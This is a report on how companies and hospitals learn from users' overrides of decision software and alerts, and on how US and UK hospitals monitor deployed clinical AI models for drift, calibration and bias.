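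Managers used the forecasting software in two stages. A logistics manager first produced a baseline forecast for each of about 350 products. If the automatic trend line didn't look right, the manager fed the software a shorter or longer sales history until it did, or dragged the line with the mouse. Managers then adjusted the baseline again at one of 17 monthly meetings, where they were supposed to add information about the market. At one meeting they looked for a reason for every movement in the last three months of sales, and the reasons they found were mostly speculative.

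The meetings took about 80 hours of managers' time a month, roughly half of one full-time job. Reworking the baselines, the first stage of the work, achieved almost nothing, since their typical error was 14.5%, compared with 14.8% for automatic forecasts that the researchers produced with similar software. The changes made in meetings helped more, reducing the typical error from 17.3% to 14.3%, but they improved only 51.3% of the adjusted forecasts.

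The managers had made forecasting the subject of a formal quality-improvement project and had invited the researchers in partly for that reason. But the company had not kept the original automatic forecasts, so the researchers had to simulate them. Staff could see how far the final forecast had missed, but not whether the software alone would have missed by more. One logistics manager told the researchers that the company was good at reporting errors but not at using its data to reduce them.

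People also had reasons not to look. Product managers gained standing by explaining their markets in meetings, and could push a forecast in a direction that suited them. Logistics managers needed baselines their colleagues would find credible. Senior managers believed the forecasts came from an advanced system, and staff still called them "System forecasts" after changing them by hand. The software company profited from selling a standard product that customers adapted for themselves, and when a forecast failed, users who had altered it were less likely to blame the software. Managers were sceptical when one of the researchers suggested a different kind of model, based on how sales rise and fall over a product's life.

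The company used the old system until 2015, when it was dropped because the parent company wanted every region to work the same way. In 2011 the parent set up a central team to oversee forecasts, and in 2013 it adopted a single software package for all regions. Nobody compared the accuracy of alternative algorithms first. One of the managers who led the change estimated that it had cut the average error by about 7 percentage points, but the company had no data to confirm this. Users of the new software could no longer alter the model's parameters, but they could still change its forecasts afterwards.

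This case gives mixed evidence on whether adjustability sustains trust. Users remained content with adjustable software for years, which fits the laboratory finding that people prefer a model they can change. But they were content with it as a tool for making their own forecasts, and routinely rejected the forecasts it made. Adjustability also hid the software's weaknesses, because users corrected a poor trend line by hand every month instead of asking for a better model. The evidence comes from interviews at one company, with no comparison group using a less adjustable system.

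### Changing the algorithm to fit the overrides

Companies can also learn from overrides how to improve their software. For *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2022), Sun, Zhang and colleagues worked with the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, whose software specifies which box warehouse workers should use for an order and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to slides by Imdahl about the study, workers chose a larger box in about three-quarters of these cases, and packing took about 50% longer when they switched.

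The researchers distinguished two reasons for these departures. Sometimes workers had information that the software lacked and found a better solution. In other cases the instructions were too complicated to follow exactly, or workers didn't want to follow them. For example, an algorithm can find an intricate way to fit items into a box, but a worker with a queue of orders may not have time to reproduce it. The first problem calls for adding the missing information to the model's data, and the second for simpler instructions, even if the original ones are mathematically correct.

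Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, then changed the algorithm's instructions for those packages in advance. To test the new version, they randomly assigned orders to it or to the original. Among the packages the model had flagged, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports an estimated saving of more than $2.6 million a year.

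This is feedback for action, tested against a control group. The workers did not have to fill in a comment box or know that anyone was learning from them. It is unknown whether they trusted the software more afterwards, and the test did not depend on it. After the repair, workers still moved almost a quarter of the selected packages, so one round of changes solved only part of the problem.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list other studies, including one in the hydropower industry, in which developers improved an algorithm after learning why users departed from it. At Zara, they concluded that the recommendations already matched what the company and its managers wanted, so they expected more benefit from changing the information on the screen. An operator has to find out whether the recommendations are sound before deciding whether to change the algorithm or try to persuade people to follow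 it. Otherwise it could slow people's work by persuading them to follow impractical instructions, or lose the benefit of a sound algorithm by rewriting it to match outdated habits.

### From a displayed number to a changed decision

Zara's revenue score and the pharmaceutical company's error figures both accurately measured something important, but neither changed what people did. A manager can't tell from a score of 62 whether to cut the price of a coat. If the score was 66 in the same week last year, though, the manager can see that something is going worse. Similarly, a forecast error of 14% means little until someone compares it with the error of the unadjusted forecast.

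Zara's managers could not tell from last year's score whether the software's price was better than theirs, because the weather and the clothes had also changed. The score probably worked by shifting their attention from unsold stock to revenue. It would be more useful to show managers how much their overrides had gained or lost last season. Companies usually can't calculate this from ordinary records, because nobody knows what would have sold at the price the manager rejected. Zalando found out by blocking a random share of overrides for two weeks. Another retailer could do the same with a few hundred products and show each manager the results by product type. Blocking overrides would be much harder to justify in a hospital, where it could hurt a patient.

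Someone must also have a reason to act on the comparison. Zara's managers had one because they earned more when revenue rose. At the pharmaceutical company, a chart showing that raising forecasts made them less accurate would have threatened the influence of the product managers, who attended the meetings where it would have been discussed. The change there came from people outside the local forecasting process who had the power to impose it. At Alibaba, the analysts used the evidence to change the algorithm, so they didn't have to convince the packers. These cases suggest sending the evidence to whoever can change the faulty part, who may not be the person whose overrides revealed the fault.

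### Why adherence is not trust

Zara's rise in adherence does not establish that managers came to trust the tool more. The researchers did not ask managers what they thought of it, and the tool's records don't show what price a manager would have chosen without it. A manager who had already decided on €15 and then saw a recommendation of €15 counts as following the advice.

Managers can appear to follow a tool's advice without looking at it. In winter 2010, at least half of the tool's recommendations were to leave a price unchanged, so a manager who never looked at the screen and never changed a price would have had an adherence of at least 50%, higher than the franchise average of 46.4%. Franchise managers also followed the advice more often when they had more prices to set, and a heavier workload can lead people to accept advice without believing it.

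A company can also raise adherence by enforcing a system's recommendations. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Business Insider, describes software that Amazon is testing to decide where warehouse staff should work. Some managers ignored its recommendations and asked engineers to switch off the automatic functions. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, they didn't trust the software, particularly when it seemed likely to leave their area short of people. According to internal documents, recommendations alone were not enough, and enforcement was the final goal for 2026. Amazon responded that the report's premise was wrong, that the software is in a small pilot where managers still make the final decisions, and that it adjusts the software in response to staff feedback.

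Enforcement would bring adherence close to 100% without convincing any of these managers. It might also make the data less accurate. According to the documents, some warehouses had concealed hours by editing time records, and a model trained on those records would misestimate how many people the work requires. One document included the claim that Amazon could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. But Zalando's experiments suggest that briefly enforcing the algorithm's choice in a random sample of cases is enough to compare it with the managers' choices.

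At the pharmaceutical company, the mismatch was reversed, and users praised their system while replacing most of its forecasts. An operator could measure how much its advice influences people, known as the weight of advice, by asking them to enter their own price or forecast for a small random sample of cases before they see the recommendation. To learn why they changed their minds, the operator would still have to ask them.

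## Hospital records of user feedback on alerts, and what was changed

When a doctor rejects an alert, the record software at many hospitals routinely prompts for a reason and stores the answer. Some hospitals have used these answers to fix their alerts. Most of the alerts follow written rules, so staff who find a fault can usually correct it directly.

### How a hospital alert works

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The software identified kidney disease from laboratory results and checked whether systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) was above 140 at the current visit and at least once in the previous two years. If a patient met both conditions, the alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart. It gave the reason for the alert,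 linked to guidelines, and offered a drug and a blood test with the boxes already ticked.

This alert was a "hard stop", meaning doctors had to respond before continuing. They could accept the orders, postpone the alert to the next visit, or override it and pick a reason from a list, with a comment if they chose "other". A "soft stop" gives the same kind of information but doesn't block the order.

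The alert appeared 1,243 times in a year. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it 14.6%. Even when they accepted an order, they usually didn't sign it. Yet doctors who saw the alert prescribed in line with its advice more often than a randomly chosen comparison group (49.9% versus 34.6%), and their patients' blood pressure improved more. The doctors probably dismissed the message and acted on it later in the visit, so a high override rate doesn't prove an alert is useless. Accepting an alert isn't always a good sign either, because in four cases a doctor seems to have ordered the drug by mistake, and one patient wrote in to ask about a drug they had never taken.

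The doctor who receives an alert usually can't edit it. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 70 clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville have trained as "Physician Builders", who can build and maintain alerts under the IT department's supervision. In two Saudi hospitals described in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022), some rules came with the software and clinical pharmacists adapted others to local practice. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the setting of *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a technical team maintains the alerts, and specialist committees decide which to add, change or retire.

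### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue, in which too many insignificant alerts lead clinicians to dismiss even important ones, is partly a loss of trust. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) describe how a flood of inappropriate alerts can make clinicians lose faith in the system. Clinicians at Brigham and Women's similarly reported that after many false alarms they stopped trusting alerts and overrode most of them, appropriate or not. Trust can be specific to one function of a system, but here bad alerts about one problem seem to have made clinicians distrust and ignore good alerts about another.

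Between June 2015 and December 2017, the Saudi hospitals' software produced 4.4 million medication alerts, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Inpatient orders produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. Nearly 80% of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug. For example, a doctor who made up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several of these.

Two pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. Because they sampled rare types of alert about as heavily as common ones, weighting the results by how often doctors overrode each type raises the figure to about 87%. Only 62% of the overrides of drug allergy alerts were appropriate, and only 43% of those for a separate type called "new drug allergy". The two types together made up about one alert in 330. Doctors may have dismissed them out of habit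 after hundreds of duplicate warnings, although the study didn't test this.

### How little feedback arrives

Doctors at the Saudi hospitals had to choose a reason for each override from a menu and were then invited to type a comment. In 38% of cases they chose "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43% "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the physician approved it. They typed something in under 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", leaving roughly one readable comment for every 1,000 overrides.

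Newer software also receives little feedback. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a Brussels hospital that answers questions about a patient's records. During a one-month pilot, 28 doctors could rate its replies, give a reason and add a comment. They rated 47 of 815 eligible replies (5.8%) and commented on 18. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students. Over five months, 1,028 people used it and left 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of its replies.

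Griot and colleagues suggest that busy staff had little reason to rate a reply that was good enough, and that every extra click put some people off. If so, the rated replies are not typical. In the pilot, 22 of the 47 ratings were negative, but the share of bad replies could have been much lower. For example, if 5% of an assistant's replies were bad, and users rated 40% of the bad replies and 3% of the good ones, about 41% of the ratings would be negative.

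Some ratings were also misleading. One doctor rated a reply positively but commented that it had misreported an eye operation. Another reported an invented statement about palliative care, then added that it was true but not yet in the notes. A count of positive and negative ratings would have misclassified the first case and left out the explanation in the second. The comments were more useful. One user noticed that the assistant seemed unable to access pathology reports, and the hospital had indexed some pathology results incorrectly.

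### What angry comments reveal

A large hospital group can collect many comments on its alerts even when few users leave them. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, which included Brigham and Women's, a student researcher happened to notice that some override comments sounded furious. The hospitals kept these comments for audit, and nobody was responsible for acting on them.

Aaron and colleagues then reviewed the comments systematically. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules had produced at least one alert, and 120 of them had at least 10 comments each. The researchers read up to 50 comments on each of these 120 rules and checked them against the rule and patients' charts. They called a rule broken if it had produced at least one alert that contradicted its stated logic, and improvable if it worked as written but did not account for something important in the chart. They found that 62 rules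 were broken, 13 were improvable and 45 had no fault.

| Alert | One user's comment | Fault | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low potassium in a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug | "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" | The alert appeared when the potassium field contained text, such as a note that the sample was spoiled | Alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week |
| Heart patient without a beta blocker | "He is on beta blocker!" | The rule left out carvedilol, which the drug list put in a separate class | Effect unknown, because staff also made other changes |
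| Blood test due for a patient taking cyclosporine | "cyclosporine is eye drops!" | The rule did not distinguish eye drops, which need no blood test, from other forms of the drug | No significant fall in alerts |

The 75 faulty rules were 27% of all the rules in use. The true share may be higher, because the researchers didn't examine rules with few comments. But they counted a rule as faulty if it produced a single wrong alert, so many of these rules may have been right most of the time. Researchers also can't use comments to find alerts that fail to appear when a patient needs them.

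The researchers tested three ways of deciding which rules to check first. When they ranked rules by how often their alerts drew a comment, only 8 of the top 20 had a fault, compared with about 12 expected from a random choice. When they ranked rules by the share of comments with angry words or punctuation, the top 20 included 16 faulty rules. Using a statistical classifier trained on labelled comments raised this to 17, but the classifier took much more work to set up. A hospital that starts with the alerts that attract the most comments may therefore take longer to find faulty rules.

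Partners now sends the team that maintains the alerts a daily email with all the comments from the previous 24 hours, with the cranky ones highlighted. The team can change the alert rules, so it can act on the comments.

### Reading comments with a language model

Vanderbilt's users wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in the year to September 2023, an average of 239 per alert. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, could summarise them. They selected eight alerts with 3,919 comments in total. Two doctors and GPT-4 each summarised the comments on each alert, and five experts rated the summaries without knowing their source.

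The experts rated the model's summaries as more complete than the doctors' (3.4 out of 5 compared with 2.7). Both scored 4.5 for accuracy, and the experts found no invented content. According to the abstract, the model's summaries were also significantly more useful, but the difference was small (4.0 compared with 3.9) and did not meet the study's threshold for significance. For an alert that recommended naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, the model's summary included the reasons that some patients already had a prescription and others had declined one. The first reason might justify changing the rule, but the second might not.

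Knowing why users object to an alert does not necessarily show what to change. In the earlier study *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a description of seven alerts and their rules and asked it to suggest improvements. Experts rated its 36 suggestions as less useful than 29 from human reviewers (2.7 compared with 3.5 out of 5), though 9 of the 20 best suggestions were ChatGPT's. One of ChatGPT's suggestions included a drug that does not exist. The human reviewers had the advantage of knowing the hospital and having already studied how the alerts worked in practice. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested whether the output led to better alerts.

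### Vanderbilt's Clickbusters programme

The human suggestions came from Clickbusters, a programme that Vanderbilt University Medical Center started in 2020 to reduce alert fatigue. The center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) reports that busy staff sometimes saw alerts as "an outright nuisance". Before the programme, 419 alerts appeared 488,425 times a week, and users accepted 1.5% of them. Only 42,982 of these appearances interrupted anyone's work, and users accepted 9.1% of those.

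Volunteers chose one or more alerts and took them through ten steps.

1. Read the rule and find out when and why the alert appears.
2. Check how often it appears and how often different groups of staff accept it.
3. Look up who built it, why, and what has changed since.
4. See it as users do, by examining a sample of cases, reading override comments and writing to the people who receive it most.
5. Review the clinical evidence.
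6. Decide whether the hospital still needs the alert, and identify possible improvements.
7. Discuss them with clinical leaders and technical staff.
8. Make the change in a development version of the software.
9. Test the change and release it.
10. Measure the results and share them.

Participants earned points, and those with the most won a "golden mouse" trophy and gift cards. Each alert was worth up to 15 points, which were then multiplied by a factor that favoured burdensome and complicated alerts. Five of the 15 points were for evaluating the result, more than for any other stage, which gave people a reason to complete the last step of the loop.

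| | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 20 | 24 different people |
| Alerts reviewed | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Changed | 13 | 29 | 42 |
| Switched off | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Left as they were | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Fewer alerts per week | 49,026 | 22,201 | 71,227 |

McCoy and colleagues reported a total reduction of 15.43%. More than half of it came from switching off one unnecessary alert about managing chronic conditions, which had appeared about 40,800 times a week. The participant who handled that alert was a primary care doctor without a Physician Builder's certificate. Technical staff made the changes that such participants proposed, so users who could not edit the software could still get a bad alert removed.

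The reduction is probably somewhat overstated. The first round ran from March to May 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals' work. To allow for outside changes, the researchers looked at alerts that nobody had modified. If those appeared 20% less often, they credited the programme with 80% of the fall in the modified alerts. This calculation is correct for an alert that staff switched off but overstates the effect for one they only narrowed. Suppose a narrowed alert went from 100 appearances to 60. Without the programme it would have fallen to 80, so the programme prevented 20 appearances, but the method gives 32.

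It is also uncertain how much the changes relieved staff. The researchers describe the reduction in terms of "clicks", but most of Vanderbilt's alerts did not interrupt anyone, and the results don't separate out those that did. The programme did not measure whether patients did better. In one award-winning change, a participant made an alert about high blood pressure in children less intrusive by replacing the pop-up with a marker beside the reading in the patient's chart.

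The leaders spent about 120 hours preparing materials and data, and participants spent between 2 hours and more than 20 on the work. Other hospitals could reuse the materials but would still need people who can edit alerts and have time to do it.

### Finding the few alerts that cause most overrides

Clickbusters participants chose from a ranked list of alerts, whereas a method developed at the Mayo Clinic is based on the pattern of overrides. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) describe their method in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. Analysts first count the alerts and decide which to examine. They then plot overrides over time, show the worst cases to a panel of experts and interview staff about any the panel can't explain. Finally, they choose which alerts to correct, compare possible solutions and recommend who should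 be responsible for each alert.

In the first half of 2023, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the 11 had steady override rates of 86% to 99%. A panel of more than 30 experts attributed the high rates to regulation for four alerts, design for three and overlapping work for one. The most frequently overridden alert asked doctors to verify the drugs a patient took at home. It appeared when doctors opened that part of the record before the pharmacists had finished their part, so its advice could be right but come too early. The four regulatory alerts prompted nurses to complete required steps, such as discharge planning. A hospital may have to keep such an alert even if almost everyone overrides it, but could still change when it appears.

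Another alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. Overrides of it rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in the rule and no recent change to it. Interviews with clinical staff pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19 around then. This was a kind of drift, and the dashboard showed the rise in overrides but not its causes. The paper's abstract doesn't report that the method reduced overrides, so the study is better evidence about how to find causes than about how to remove them.

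### Why known problems remain

Hospitals don't always remove the bad alerts they find. At Brigham and Women's, the technical team meets every month to review alerts that users almost never accept, usually 1% of the time or less. The team proposes changes to the committee that approved the alert, but the committee is often reluctant to agree. As a result, the hospital retires between zero and two alerts a month from a pool of thousands. At two a month, retiring 5% of a pool of 2,000 would take more than four years. Vanderbilt switched off a similar number per month during Clickbusters, but from a pool of 419, and it also changed 42 others.

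Interviews with 22 people, held between September 2023 and March 2024, suggest why. Safety leaders worried more about a missing alert than about a false alarm, partly because regulators might blame the hospital for a missed step. One committee member said that the organisation did not trust clinicians to do the right thing unprompted. Changes could also take months, because a proposal had to pass from one committee to another.

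The two sides also defined success differently. Administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed, while clinicians wanted it to improve patients' care. The cyclosporine alert in the table of angry comments worked as designed when it appeared for patients using eye drops, so an administrator could have called it a success despite the clinicians' comments.

One clinical lead said that users could report problems only in the comment section, which was "very angry, like any comment section". Yet five years earlier, researchers in the same hospital group had found that angry comments were a good guide to faulty rules. It is unclear from the interviews whether the daily email was still in use. The interviews may also over-represent people with strong opinions, since only four of the roughly 444 clinicians messaged volunteered, and colleagues suggested the other 11 interviewees.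 The account of how alerts are retired is more reliable because it comes from people who run the process.

### When feedback changes what clinicians do

In audit and feedback, a hospital or researcher measures clinicians' practice, compares it with a standard and shows them the result. This feedback is about the clinicians' performance rather than the software's, but research on it can help explain when showing people evidence changes what they do, which also matters for alerts.

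The largest summary is *Audit and feedback*, published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research. The latest version, from 2026, has the same main results as the 2025 version (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues), and both cover evidence only up to June 2020. The review includes 292 randomised trials. Across the measured outcomes, the median increase in recommended practice was 2.7 percentage points, the weighted average increase was 6.2 points, and a quarter of outcomes improved by 8.6 points or more. Many trials combined feedback with training or reminders, which also contributed to the effects.

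The table shows how features of the feedback were related to the size of its effect.

| Feature | Result in the latest review |
|---|---|
| An action plan with specific advice | Larger effect |
| Comparison with top performers or a benchmark | Larger effect |
| Comparison with the average of all colleagues | No significant difference |
| Data on the individual instead of the team | Larger effect |
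| Support from a respected colleague the person knows | Larger effect |
| Helping to write the action plan | No significant difference |
| Repeated feedback | Smaller effect |

The result for repetition was unexpected because an earlier Cochrane review of 140 trials, summarised in *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, had linked larger effects to feedback given more than once, with explicit targets and an action plan. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* also favoured frequent feedback with specific goals. The new result does not prove that repetition is harmful. As *Feedback GAP* points out about the earlier findings, comparing different trials is less reliable than testing two kinds of feedback against each other in the same trial. Researchers may have repeated feedback mainly where habits were hard to change. For now, a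 hospital has better grounds for adding a target and an action plan than for sending the same chart more often.

The evidence on comparisons fits what happened at Zara, where a revenue score seemed to change managers' decisions only after they could compare it with last year's. Having an action plan was associated with better practice, but helping to write the plan made no detectable difference. This result gives less support to the idea that people must have a say.

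### Whether better alerts restore trust

Few of these studies measured trust. Samal and colleagues counted orders and overrides, McCoy and colleagues counted alerts, and the trials in the Cochrane review measured clinical practice. The Brigham and Women's interviews recorded a loss of trust, but they took place once and did not follow a repair. According to McCoy and colleagues, Clickbusters made its 24 volunteers more involved in improving alerts, but that doesn't show how the hospital's other staff felt.

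A higher acceptance rate after a clean-up would not alone show that trust had returned. Before Clickbusters, Vanderbilt's users accepted about 7,300 alerts a week. If the hospital removed 71,227 weekly alerts that nobody accepted and users behaved as before, the acceptance rate would rise from 1.5% to 1.8%.

Alerts that nobody has modified would provide a better test. If false alarms from one alert make clinicians distrust others, removing those false alarms should lead clinicians to accept more of the unmodified alerts. The hospital already has the records to check this, but it would also have to compare a sample of those alerts with patients' charts to see whether the advice was right.

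## Who monitors deployed models, and what the rules require

An angry comment about a rule-based alert could lead hospital staff straight to a missing drug or a misread field. With a learned model, a nurse who sees a wrong risk score usually can't tell whether the model is faulty or the patient was unusual, and neither can a committee that reads the nurse's comment. To find out, someone has to measure the model's results over many patients.

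### What to measure

Analysts can check a model's inputs before they know what happened to the patients. If a laboratory changes the code for a blood test, the model may receive blanks where it used to receive results. Monitoring software can count missing values, compare current patients with those in the training data and flag unusual images. A change in the inputs gives staff something to investigate, but it does not prove that the model has become less accurate.

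Checking calibration also requires outcomes. If a model gives each of 200 patients a 20% risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, about 40 should return. If 56 do, the model is probably underestimating the risk, because a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A common measure of accuracy, how well the model ranks patients by risk, can miss this fault because the ranking doesn't change if everyone's risk rises by the same proportion. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on models after development, describes a study by Chi and colleagues in which calibration deteriorated while the ranking remained fairly stable.

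An overall error rate can also hide a group for whom the model works badly. Analysts can calculate error rates by sex, age or ethnicity, but the number of cases in each group soon becomes small. If a model catches 6 of the 10 complications in one group, its true detection rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere between 26% and 88%. One hospital might need years to collect enough cases, which is a good reason to combine results from several hospitals.

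### Late and missing outcomes

An analyst who counts February's readmissions on 3 March will find too few, because patients discharged late in the month still have weeks left in the 30-day follow-up period. The model will seem to have overestimated the risk of readmission. The analyst should count only patients whose 30 days are over, but by then any fault in the model will have affected a month of patients.

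Besides the complications that a model's own warnings prevent, the records may lack those that patients take to another hospital.

Automation can also remove a source of data about outcomes. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, which UK law does not currently allow. Hospitals can check human reports by auditing discrepancies between readers, but if no person reads the X-ray, there is no human report to compare with the software's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software labels normal. If they read 600 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than roughly 0.5% of all the X-rays it labels normal are wrongly labelled. Waiting for incident reports would probably not be enough,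 because staff report few problems with medical devices.

### Alarm limits and an agreed response

All these measurements vary by chance, so analysts need to set a limit beyond which they investigate. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of US hospital practice and regulation, describes a model for diagnosing COVID-19. Over 19 weeks, the probability that the model ranked a patient with the disease above one without it was about 0.70, but it ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. An alarm set at 0.68 would have gone off even though the model's performance was broadly steady.

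A tighter limit finds faults sooner but causes more false alarms. A team that runs 50 checks a week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect two or three false alarms a week. The people who monitor a model can develop alert fatigue, just as its users can.

The team should agree on a response before the first alarm, since people may be tempted to explain away a bad result when switching off the model would be inconvenient. The plan should name who will investigate, set a deadline, state who may restrict or withdraw the model, and explain how staff will work without it. It can also list what to check first, as in this example.

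| Signal | Possible causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| More missing or unusual inputs | A new scanner or a changed test code | The data feed |
| More positive outputs than expected | Sicker patients, a software update or drift | A sample of the positive cases |
| Predicted risks too low | A change in patients or treatment | Whether recalibration on recent cases corrects them |
| More misses in one group | Poor training data for that group, or chance | Results for the same group at other hospitals |
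| Users agree with the model more often | Users have learned when it is right, or have stopped checking | Cases that users judge without seeing its answer |

### A test with chest X-rays in Britain

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried several of these checks on two commercial programs that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays, at two large organisations in Britain's National Health Service. In their federated system, each site processed its own images and shared only summary results, which reached a dashboard about 20 seconds after an image arrived. The X-rays were old, so the programs did not affect anyone's care. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

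To check the inputs, the researchers used another model to turn each X-ray into a set of numbers describing its appearance, then calculated how far each image was from the average. At Site 1, 78 of 898 X-rays were beyond the limit. Most of these had a visible cause, such as a badly positioned patient, an implant or an artefact in the image. Staff could correct some of these by retaking the X-ray.

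The number of flagged images is a poor measure of overall image quality, however. The researchers set the limit slightly above the cutoff for the most unusual 10% of images, so the software was bound to flag just under 10%. They also don't report how many of the other 820 images had similar problems.

To monitor the outputs, they estimated how often each program should report a given finding in patients of a particular age and sex. They then used a cumulative sum, a running total of the evidence that the odds of a positive output had doubled. If p is the expected probability, each X-ray changes the total by

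ln(2 ÷ (1 + p)) if the program reports the finding

ln(1 ÷ (1 + p)) if it does not

When p is 10%, a positive output adds 0.60 to the total and a negative one subtracts 0.10. In the standard version of this method, the total can't go below zero. It tends to stay low if nothing has changed, but rises by an average of 0.03 per X-ray if the odds have doubled. A separate calculation tests for halved odds. The researchers ran 5,000 simulations for each finding and chose limits that gave about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

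Three findings from one program and one from the other crossed a limit. For example, one program reported calcium in the aorta less often than expected. Neither vendor had updated its program during the study, and the researchers did not adjust the limits for the number of checks they ran. With 40 findings checked in both directions, chance alone would push about four past a limit. The method also doesn't measure whether outputs are right. If a program missed ten more tumours and raised ten more false alarms, its number of positive outputs would stay the same.

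Four readers at each site also reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. They had to accept or reject each program's full list of findings. At Site 1, agreement began at about 72% and showed no upward trend. At Site 2, the fitted trend implies a rise from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last.

In the abstract, the researchers interpret this rise as a sign of automation bias, an overreliance on automated advice. But they had no independent record of which outputs were right, and they acknowledge that the readers may have learned when to trust the program. One Site 2 reader agreed more over time and another agreed less, but neither crossed the limit for a confirmed change. Working conditions may also have mattered, since Site 2's readers were senior trainees who did the reviews alongside their clinical duties, while Site 1's were experienced radiographers with time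 set aside.

The platform deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers tried to retrieve Site 2's data too late, so they have no input or output results for that site. They recommend that hospitals decide in advance how long to keep monitoring data. They also did not test what staff would do after an alarm, so the study provides evidence that hospitals can run these checks, but not that the checks lead to repairs.

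### What US hospitals say they do

In a 2024 survey funded by ONC, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive models connected to their record software. The table shows how many of those hospitals checked their models.

| Check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% |

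Apparently, only about 3% to 5% of hospitals said they did not do a given check at all. The "don't know" answers are more worrying because the respondent was typically the chief information officer. If that officer does not know whether anyone monitors the models, warnings about them may not be reaching senior management.

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, which uses the same survey, reports that 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after introduction. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites that figure as evidence of a systemic failure. According to ONC's breakdown, however, 58% of hospitals monitored all or most of their models, and 79% monitored at least some.

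Testing seems to be improving. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that checked all or most models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. A *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 data looked at local testing, meaning tests on a hospital's own patients. MedTech Dive reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them for accuracy and 44% tested them for bias. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* also gives the 44% figure.

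Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and about half did not respond to the 2024 survey. The researchers weighted the results to account for the missing responses. "Evaluation or monitoring" could also mean anything from one test after installation to a weekly check with an alarm.

Nearly three-quarters of hospitals said more than one group or person was accountable for evaluating their models. The most common were a special AI committee (66%) and department leaders (60%). ONC compares this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors all check financial models. Shared oversight can catch more faults, but only if each group knows its own job. AMIA, an association of health informatics professionals, proposes that organisations decide who monitors performance, who manages updates and who is responsible when a model changes.

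Monitoring work is growing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Hospitals with at least one of 16 listed uses had an average of 9.4. The uses include predicting patients' risks, scheduling and writing notes, and each may need different checks. Small and independent hospitals use predictive models less often, and ONC found that small hospitals were also less likely to test the ones they had.

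### How much evidence there is on live monitoring

Experts widely agree that organisations should monitor models. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reports that 16 of 19 governance frameworks call for it. Evidence on how monitoring works in practice is much scarcer. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records and found 18 studies that met their criteria, but only a few of these monitored a model during live use. Most of that direct evidence came from wealthy countries, and much of it concerned radiology.

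Some studies describe feedback collected so that people could act on it. Cook and colleagues monitored how often radiology software failed and whether images reached the right program. In response to problems, staff changed the rules for sending images and replaced a model. In work by Thomas and colleagues, consultants gave second opinions, and staff tracked patients who came back and compared versions of the software.

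Testing a model in silent mode can reveal faults before they do harm. El Arab and colleagues report that a model Kwong and colleagues tested this way performed much worse than it had on older data.

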